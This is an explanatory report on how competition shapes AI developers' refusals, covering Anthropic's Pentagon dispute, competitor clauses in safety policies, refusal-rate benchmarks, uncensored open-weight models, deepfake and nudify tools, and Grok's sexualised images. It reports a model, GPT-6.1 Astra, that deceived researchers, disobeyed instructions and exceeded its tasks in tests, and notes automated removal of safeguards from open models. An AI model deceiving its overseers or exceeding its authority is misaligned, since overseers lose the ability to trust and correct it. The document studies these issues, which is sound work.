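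OpenAI's contract allows the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, a permission Anthropic had withheld. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which need not mean that a person approves each strike. A weapon could therefore comply with the directive and OpenAI's contract but break Anthropic's rule. OpenAI said the Pentagon could not widen its permission by changing its own policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it.

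The first version of the surveillance clause also relied on existing law. Critics pointed out that American agencies can lawfully buy people's location records and other personal data from brokers, and that AI could combine them into detailed profiles. Within days OpenAI announced an amendment that prohibits intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. OpenAI also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the original deal had looked opportunistic and sloppy.

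After the amendment, the two companies' positions on surveillance were close, at least in writing. The word "intentional" leaves room for an agency to collect data about Americans while looking for something else. Anthropic had already warned of this problem, saying that Claude might gather more about Americans than its user intended.

OpenAI may have had better means of enforcing its limits. It said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep its own safety filters in place and involve staff with security clearances. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. Amodei nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his employees. A filter that checks one request at a time could not easily determine whether a person will later approve a strike, or whether a list of names belongs to a surveillance programme.

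Without the full contract, outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI conceded. That leaves room for critics to say it agreed to supply both refused uses wherever they are lawful, and for OpenAI to say it supplied neither. But the Pentagon did not depend on OpenAI alone. A customer that wants a single system needs only one willing supplier, and xAI had already accepted the "all lawful use" standard without announcing comparable limits.

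### How quickly and how well rivals replaced Claude

The Pentagon signed substitute suppliers before it excluded Anthropic or within hours afterward. Deploying their models takes longer because the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The chief information officer allowed 180 days for the change, a period that ended on 1 September.

The delay may not have disrupted the Pentagon much, because both Trump's and Hegseth's orders allowed Claude to stay in use during the transition. An abrupt departure by Anthropic might have prevented some use in the meantime, but the company had offered an orderly handover. Google had in effect given the Pentagon one by working until its Maven contract expired.

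For ordinary military work, such as analysing documents, the replacement rate is therefore probably close to 1. It is much harder to estimate for the two uses that Anthropic refused, because Claude had never been available for them and the Pentagon says it does not want them. Rival developers certainly gave permission for these uses, but there is no public information on whether the Pentagon has acted on it. Outsiders therefore cannot say how much surveillance or autonomous warfare Anthropic's refusal would have prevented if every other developer had refused too.

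Several signs suggest that the substitutes were weaker, at least at first. Hegseth praised Claude even while threatening Anthropic. He also considered compelling Anthropic to supply it, which would have made little sense if another model did the job equally well. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Lin cites news reports that the NSA and NASA began using it within weeks, although the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which still had Anthropic on its blacklist. This evidence doesn't compare the models on military tasks, but it does suggest that officials made exceptions when a rival could not offer the same thing.

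### What Anthropic lost and gained

The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $30 billion in April 2026, so the direct loss was well under 1% of its sales. Anthropic may not have lost the full amount. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but the government argued in California that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated.

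Anthropic stood to lose far more from other customers' reactions. One partner, which had been paying it millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, an agency whose work does not involve autonomous weapons. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. The company told Lin's court that the full set of measures would reduce its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

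Anthropic made that forecast while seeking the court's help, though the government offered nothing to rebut it. Reuters later reported that Anthropic said the March designation had already cost it billions. Lin's injunction had suspended the broadest measures since March, which should have prevented at least part of the forecast loss.

Anthropic also gained customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps the day after the ban, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that US removals of the ChatGPT app had jumped 295% from the day before. But consumers who switched on principle may switch back, and most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. When the government pointed out in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since the dispute began, Lin replied that her injunction had protected it. Demand for Anthropic's coding tools was also growing very fast at the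 time, so neither its revenue nor its valuation can show whether it gained financially by refusing.

### Whether rivals moved towards the refusal

OpenAI's amendment to its Pentagon contract is the best evidence that Anthropic's refusal affected OpenAI's terms. The refusal had given journalists and OpenAI's own employees a contract to compare with OpenAI's, and OpenAI tightened its wording within days of signing. OpenAI also said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms OpenAI had received.

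The Information reported in April that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful government purpose in classified work. The agreement said that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that Google had no right to veto lawful government decisions. Anthropic's two concerns had become standard subjects in the industry's contracts, but Google's terms were more a statement of intent than a limit it could enforce.

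Some employees at Google and OpenAI went further than their employers. Hundreds signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the Pentagon deal. Staff from both companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Industry associations that represent large technology companies also filed in support. In the appeals court, fifteen groups of non-parties filed briefs for Anthropic, and one person, Thayer, filed for the government.

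No frontier developer other than Anthropic is known to have given up Pentagon work over the "any lawful use" clause. This resembles Ziegler and colleagues' laboratory market, where most people made trades they disapproved of. The other developers also had a new reason to comply, because they had seen what happened to Anthropic.

### Replacement by a rival and punishment by the customer

Nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and use another developer. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its vendor, and her injunction allowed it to end its Anthropic contracts lawfully. The lawsuits were about measures that went beyond replacing Anthropic.

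| Measure | Effect on Anthropic | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| President's order, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using its products | Lin blocked the agencies that had acted on it from enforcing it |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Military contractors stop all business with it | Lin found it unlawful |
| Designation under section 3252 | It cannot supply national security systems | Lin found it unlawful |
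| Designation under section 4713 | The Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude in the Pentagon's systems | The appeals court upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

The last measure is the hardest to classify. It resembles replacement because it concerns the Pentagon's own systems, and a customer may reasonably tell its contractors which components to avoid. But it also discourages contractors from using Claude elsewhere, since keeping a separate AI system for military work is expensive. After the September ruling, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

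A customer that threatens to punish a supplier for refusing can get it to accept the work even when no competitor would take its place. Suppose again that Alder would make a profit of $4 million from the debt collectors' contract, that its managers would give up $5 million to avoid the harm, and that no other company can do the work. Alder refuses. But if the customer can also cost Alder $10 million of its other business, refusing costs $14 million, and Alder accepts.

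Unlike an ordinary debt collector, a government can influence what many other customers buy. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. A developer that signs the Pentagon's clause after seeing this may care about the same limits as Anthropic and may not be thinking about its rivals at all.

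A customer can realistically exclude a supplier only if it can manage without that supplier. Hegseth made his threat three days before the deadline, when xAI had already agreed to his terms and OpenAI was negotiating. If every frontier developer had kept the same two limits, he could not have excluded them all without giving up the most capable models. He would have had to accept the limits, wait for another supplier or use the Defense Production Act to compel one of the developers.

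## What AI developers' safety policies say about competitors

Although AI developers seldom announce when they give way to competition, several have written in their published safety policies that their precautions against catastrophes may depend on what their rivals do. These competitor clauses are unusually direct evidence that standards depend on rivals, because the developers wrote them voluntarily and before any particular contract was at stake.

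### Thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

A frontier safety policy lists capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards its developer promises once a model has them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund's analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

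A model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds when it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Past that point, Anthropic promises to screen requests and answers with separate programs called classifiers, restrict exemptions to trusted users, reward outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and protect the model against theft. Anthropic activated these safeguards in May 2025.

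The safety policies concern catastrophes, so a rule like Alder's against pressing distressed debtors would appear in a usage policy, and Alder's managers could drop it without changing the safety policy. The clauses about competitors are therefore evidence of how developers reason about rivals, but they don't apply to most decisions to refuse a customer or a use.

### The clauses of five developers

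OpenAI added its clause in an April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires in the same area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, say publicly that it is making the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

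The condition about overall risk is a version of the replacement argument. If OpenAI's filters turn away 100 people who want help with a weapon, and 95 of them can get equally good help from a rival's unprotected model, removing the filters would help only five more people. OpenAI can use the clause only where the replacement rate, the share of people turned away who can get equally good help elsewhere, is close to 1, and it has to show this rather than assume it. The promise to stay stricter than the rival keeps two developers from repeatedly weakening their safeguards in response to each other, since neither may go below the other, but it offers little protection if the rival has no safeguards at all.

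In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind treats some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless other developers adopt them too. It says its own use of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar procedures. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't specify conditions for using this exception or commit to announcing when it does.

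The strictest tier of Meta's February 2025 framework, at which Meta promises to stop development, covers models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. The framework has no separate exception for competitors' actions, but if rivals' models count among the alternatives, a model that only matches them is not unique, and the threshold rises as rivals release more models. xAI's August 2025 framework uses fixed test scores, such as answering fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. These limits don't depend on what rivals do, although xAI can revise them.

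Anthropic's clause on competitors is the most elaborate. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allows the company to argue that its models add little to the risks other developers' models already pose. If it relies on that argument while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publicly explain the comparison.

| Developer and version | Trigger | What may be relaxed | Who decides | What must be disclosed |
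|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies proceeding partly by comparison with rivals | The stronger safeguards it recommends for the whole industry | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy; also the board and a trust if the comparison plays a major role | How it compares with rivals, how this affected the decision, the benefits of proceeding, and its efforts to obtain regulation |
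| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards in the same area of capability | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | The change, and evidence that OpenAI remains stricter |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar procedures | Its use of the framework's procedures | Not specified for this exception | Nothing specific |
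| Meta, February 2025 | No separate clause; alternatives may make a model less "unique" | The strictest tier may not apply | Company leadership | Nothing specific |
| xAI, August 2025 | No limit tied to rivals | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The trust in the first row is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Developers often revise these documents, so later versions of the four 2025 texts may differ.

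The absence of a clause about competitors is weak evidence that a developer's policy is strict. xAI's limits do not depend on what its rivals do, yet it was the first to accept the Pentagon's "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

### From a promise to pause to version 3.0

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to present its policy as a promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not make a model safe enough, whatever other companies did.

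The 2023 version of Anthropic's safety policy included an exception in a footnote. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help to stop it. The second version, in 2024, made the exception much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would also press the American government to act.

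Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, moved this reasoning from the footnote to the introduction. Anthropic described a collective action problem in which the overall danger depends on every developer's choices. In this argument from market selection, if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

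In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons for the rewrite besides competition. One was that its tests were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also been slow to act, and one company might be unable to build some of the safeguards that future models might need. A RAND report had called the highest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, "currently not possible".

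The ambiguous tests and unattainable security would be problems even for a developer with no rivals, but that developer could wait for better tests and security. A developer with rivals risks falling behind if it waits, so technical difficulty becomes a reason to proceed.

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. The plans and recommendations are nearly the same for basic chemical and biological weapons, and differ most for AI that can automate AI research.

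| Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Fund ambitious research projects on security | Show that even attackers backed by leading states are unlikely to gain catastrophic capabilities by stealing or misusing a model |
| Log all critical AI development and search the logs for threats | Show that no insider, including the chief executive, can get around the limits on use |
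| Test models systematically for dangerous behaviour | Show that models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves |
| Publish reports on the results, with external review | Hold the evidence to very high standards, because AI systems may have tampered with it |

The entries on the left are activities that Anthropic can complete, and it promises to do them whatever its rivals do. Most of those on the right are results it might fail to achieve, and it says it cannot commit to these results unilaterally.

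### The appendix on competitors

An appendix to version 3.0 sets out when rivals' conduct would oblige Anthropic to do more. It covers three situations.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it has one, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
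- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The appendix doesn't cover the most likely case. Suppose Alder has adopted Anthropic's policy, and Alder, Birch and Cedar all have highly capable models. Birch can prove that its models are safe, but Cedar cannot. The first commitment doesn't apply because Alder is not in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because Cedar lacks that proof. Alder must then try to copy Birch's cheaper safeguards but has no duty to delay. One lax competitor near the frontier is enough to release Alder from a duty to delay, just as some customers need only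 one willing supplier.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since and kept these three commitments in each revision. The table covers every version and is based on Anthropic's published changelogs and summaries.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Original policy |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | More flexible thresholds and testing; full assessments every six months instead of three; broader exception for rivals' conduct |
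| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Security standard no longer has to cover sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment dropped; own plans separated from industry recommendations; appendix on competitors, public safety goals and regular Risk Reports added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold redefined; Anthropic states that it may pause even when the appendix does not require it |
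| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Trust may demand external reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons revised |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; redactions must be disclosed; fully unredacted Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all cleared staff |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December 2026.

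A model counts as "highly capable" only if it crosses the AI research threshold, so changes to that threshold affect which models qualify. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Version 3.1 offered two tests: models that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or an observed or expected doubling of the pace of progress that was plausibly due to automated research. Version 3.4 narrowed the second test, so that the threshold is not crossed if AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress is steady or slowing.

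On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it already had. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet it, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, but because the appendix also covers models that Anthropic will "imminently" develop, the first commitment may soon matter in practice, if it doesn't already.

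### The dispute over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, defended it in a personal essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was giving up "hard commitments". He replied that the company had always been free to revise the policy and had always warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments, but he conceded that readers could easily have got another impression. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* more bluntly that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors went ahead.

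The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had reached a higher threshold, because each one required very costly safeguards or even a pause. Williams and Freund consider three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and actually pause, and so fall behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added; or openly drop the promise and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, though their initial reaction was negative, and note that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

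Williams and Freund also see several drawbacks to Anthropic dropping its public promise to pause. Breaking the promise would have brought scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown governments that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They argue that a report that admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies release will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them without publishing anything in return. Williams and Freund add that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic did. They say Anthropic could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

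The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treated the rewrite as a matter of trust, since a company that changes a promise before it becomes binding gives people less reason to believe its next one. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told *Time* that if there were no fixed thresholds, danger might increase gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that one can be "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Version 3.0 is open to this objection because its main commitments to delay depend on how Anthropic compares with its competitors, and would let it proceed if everybody's safeguards were inadequate.

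The case for honesty is strong, but it doesn't settle how low the unconditional promises should be. Anthropic could have kept the demanding standard as its starting point, moved the exception out of the footnote, and attached OpenAI's conditions to it. Anthropic would still have been tempted to understate its own contribution to the risk, but the same is true under version 3.0, which also allows arguments based on rivals' models. The main safeguard in version 3.0 is that the board and the trust must approve any decision in which such an argument plays a major part.

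### Whether the clauses make it easier to lower a standard

Anthropic's old policy required demanding safeguards unless a rival lacked them. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic starts lower and adds safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead. So when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are, it now defaults to the lower standard instead of the higher one. This will happen often, because rivals' precautions are hard to observe. According to the appendix, in many cases Anthropic "will not have enough information" to tell which situation it is in.

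The wording of these clauses could therefore lead two developers with the same values to different outcomes. If Alder and Birch each promise strong safeguards unless the other lacks them, both start with strong safeguards and have no reason to change. If each promises strong safeguards only once the other has demonstrated them, both can wait indefinitely without breaking a promise, so one has to go first. Anthropic says it intends to demonstrate its own precautions in ways that others can check, which would help if its rivals have similar clauses.

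A downward clause, which lets a developer weaken its safeguards if a rival does, could in theory deter the rival from doing so. The rival gains less by weakening its filters if it expects the developer to do the same. But the public would bear most of the harm from the developer's response, and a rival that never planned to be careful would not be deterred.

No developer is publicly known to have relaxed a particular safeguard under one of these clauses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case about misaligned models on eight claims, none of which is about competitors. They include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that the expected harm from known problems is low. If the risk is low in absolute terms, a developer does not need to argue that others would cause it anyway. The clauses will not get a real test until a developer concludes that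 its own models are dangerous and still wants to continue.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the closest thing to a documented use of a competitor exception. Anthropic accepted the reasoning behind its exception and rewrote the policy before any rival had triggered the exception. It kept its existing safeguards but gave up a promise about future models. This suggests that the wording of a clause may matter less than a company's freedom to replace the whole document.

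Rivals can also copy each other's safety measures. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one, and that some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei has an interest in this conclusion, though the spread of the policies is documented. That spread also supports Williams and Freund's worry, because companies that copied Anthropic's commitments may copy their removal.

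### Releases that developers held back

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The launch had been due in October. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Gangwar (2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), the model had disobeyed instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had expected it to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help.

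OpenAI kept this restriction under heavy competition, in a month when it had already released three other models. A company that always matched its least careful rival would have launched. But the decision only mildly tested OpenAI's resistance to competition, because customers don't want an assistant that deceives them or uses their accounts without permission. A debt collector does want calls that press anxious debtors, so Alder loses business by refusing to provide them. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra, and the delay lasted only weeks because it released an improved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

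OpenAI's competitor clause would probably not have allowed the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in any case. The April 2025 framework ties the clause to the tracked dangers of biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. The model failed on honesty and on staying within its authority, which are not on that list.

Anthropic went further at the end of November, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei still rejects a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A pause in releases costs a developer sales, but the developer can keep training models and using them in its own research, so it loses less of its competitive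 position than it would under the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023.

### What the texts cannot show

A reader of version 3.0 alone would not have predicted this pause, because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause nine months earlier. Companies can also do less than their policies require. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, but outsiders learned of these lapses only because the company disclosed them.

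Developers can also loosen a standard without mentioning rivals. Anthropic's security standard stopped requiring protection against sophisticated insiders in May 2025, the same month the company first put the standard into effect. Anthropic said the threats in question did not warrant such protection. That may well be true, but the changelog would look the same if competition had played any part in the decision.

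The developer usually decides when a threshold applies. Anthropic says its threshold for automated research "has proven difficult to operationalize". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR reached that view with access to extensive private data that readers of the published policy do not have.

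## Counts of AI tools that offer what the main developers refuse

OpenAI's competitor clause applies only if a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders can partly check whether such systems exist by sending the same requests to many models and by counting the tools people can download or visit. These counts are good evidence that a substitute exists, but much weaker evidence of how many people use it, which the replacement rate depends on.

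### The same requests sent to different developers' models

Developers often refuse through their models, which decline individual requests. *RefusalBench*, released in May 2026, gave identical biology prompts to models from many developers and found the widest spread in refusal rates among recent tests. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.9% of them. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Meta's Llama 3.3 each refused 0.6%. The average was 30.2%, or 47.3% if partial answers and failures to respond also count as refusals.

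A scientist whose request Kimi refuses can therefore get an answer from at least three other models. But developers differed most on prompts that the researchers had written as legitimate requests, and three models refused more than half of those. When a less restrictive developer's model answers these requests, it corrects the mistake of the models that refused.

Models differ less on requests that are plainly harmful. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (September 2026), six models each received 97 harmful prompts from a public collection, once each. The models refused between 70.1% and 95.9% of the prompts in their own words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (August 2026) sorts about 200 responses per model into 14 categories of harm. Taken together, its models refused about 95% of requests about violent crime, compared with 47% of requests for specialised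 advice. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 refused everything in several of the most severe categories but only 50% of requests about weapons of mass harm. That figure may rest on about 14 prompts, given 200 responses across 14 categories, and it excludes any requests that the developer's service blocked.

Those blocked requests matter because many developers run separate filters that stop a request before the model answers. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* reports that, on one set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, filters stopped 17.4% of the requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused only another 6.2%. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets no such filter.

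An average refusal rate is also a poor measure of whether a determined person can get an answer, because they can try several models until one answers. A model that doesn't refuse may still give a useless answer, and the rate doesn't measure that.

Refusal rates also change between versions. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases in two rounds and found that the newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors, although Claude models refused most in both rounds. Competition could have caused the drop, or developers could have been fixing needless refusals like those *RefusalBench* recorded.

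### Open-weight models published without safeguards

Someone refused by every closed developer may still find an open-weight model whose safeguards another user has removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 such models on Hugging Face, published by at least 1,055 accounts between January 2024 and early March 2026. Users had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, many of which can run on ordinary computers. Excluding these copies, about 89 new uncensored models appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards, once software had automated the removal of safeguards.

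An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), identified more such models. It counted 11,598, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. The two counts don't show a trend, because the researchers used different methods and only 10a Labs separated originals from copies. Downloads also don't measure the number of users, because one person or automated system can download a model many times. The ten most popular models account for at least 25 million of the downloads.

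10a Labs also looked for software built on these models and found 1,643 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A single AI model classified 411 of them as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgement. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 a month by late 2025. That growth began before the surge in new models and followed changes that made models easier to install. If people mostly use the few models that are simple to set up, adding one more to the many without safeguards probably does little to increase supply.

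Many of these models are also weak. In the 10a Labs count, 41% of the entries have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that suits laptops. The best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, but models that small are much further behind. Models without safeguards also don't always comply. In a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj that 10a Labs cites, they answered 74.1% of unsafe requests.

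Removing one copy does little to reduce what is available. After 10a Labs had collected its data, an account that had made 936 of the compressed copies disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models persist elsewhere. Three accounts, including that one, had made 52% of all the copies, so 10a Labs argues that acting against redistributors would achieve more than acting against the original makers. It gives no figures on whether downloads fell when the account disappeared, which would test that argument.

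### Downloadable models of real people

The most detailed counts are of tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent. Hobbyists make some of these tools by adapting open-weight image models to reproduce one person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand*, an Oxford Internet Institute study by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site where people share image models. Together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. The first appeared in November 2022, and by December 2024 users were adding almost 2,400 a month.

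Not all of the people depicted were celebrities; one had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. In a closer check of models adapted from two popular families, 96% of those that reproduced a real person targeted women.

The study also compares two hosts with different rules. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represents. Civitai allowed models of real people but prohibited sexual depictions of them on its pages, so an uploader could comply by choosing modest sample images. Hawkins and colleagues found that 3.8% of the model variants they examined on Hugging Face reproduced a real person, compared with 18.5% on Civitai. Hugging Face's stricter rule may have led some uploaders to use Civitai instead. But Civitai also attracts more people who make images as a hobby, and the researchers selected models differently on the two sites, so the gap doesn't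 measure how many uploaders moved.

Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons. Most of the models did not openly advertise a sexual purpose. About 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were labeled "sexy" and 0.2% were labeled "nude". Makers had a reason to avoid such labels, so the share intended for sexual images is probably higher. Each download could lead to thousands of images or to none, and nobody can count them because people run the models on their own computers.

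### Websites that undress people in photographs

"Nudify" sites require no skill to use. A user uploads a photograph of a clothed person, and the site returns a nude image. Published figures for their traffic differ severalfold, mainly because researchers count different sets of sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) includes sites that advertise undressing, as well as face-swapping and photo-editing sites that people can misuse. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* and Mantzarlis's *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026) each track ten leading sites that advertise undressing. Graphika, a company that analyses online networks, made an early count in 2023.

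| Who counted | Period | Sites | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphika | One month in 2023 | 34 | Over 24 million unique visitors |
| Indicator | October 2025 | 10 | Over 10 million visits |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40.1 million unique visitors a month |
| Institute for Strategic Dialogue | December 2025 to February 2026 | The 10 largest of the 181 | 161 million visits, about 54 million a month |
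| Mantzarlis | October 2026 | 10 | Over 38 million visits |

The two October figures suggest that traffic almost quadrupled in a year, but they may not cover the same ten sites. Visitors also don't necessarily make images.

There are fewer suppliers than sites. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier sites and found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an operator. Some operators seem to keep spare sites in case they lose one. Many sites give away the first few pictures, then charge a dollar or less each. At those prices, a mainstream developer's refusal is unlikely to stop people who are looking for such a site, but it may stop others.

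### What happened when Grok supplied the images

Early 2026 provided some evidence about people who had not gone looking for such tools. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the site, to undress women in photographs. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. It estimates that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted sexualised images of men and children and put the total at about 3 million, including more than 23,000 of children.

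When xAI's Grok began to supply what its main rivals refused, some of the use was almost certainly new rather than drawn away from nudify sites, which suggests that the rivals' refusals had been having some effect. Grok was free to use on a network where people already had accounts, and it posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman who had shared the photograph. Nudify sites could not offer that audience, and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many of the people making requests wanted to humiliate the woman in front of others.

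It is harder to say how much of Grok's output was new. Conger and colleagues compare it with MrDeepFakes, a forum that held 43,000 sexual videos at its peak in 2023. Nudify sites would be a better comparison, but nobody has published a count of their images. If one in ten of their 40 million monthly visitors made a single picture, the sites would produce 4 million a month, more than either estimate for Grok's nine days.

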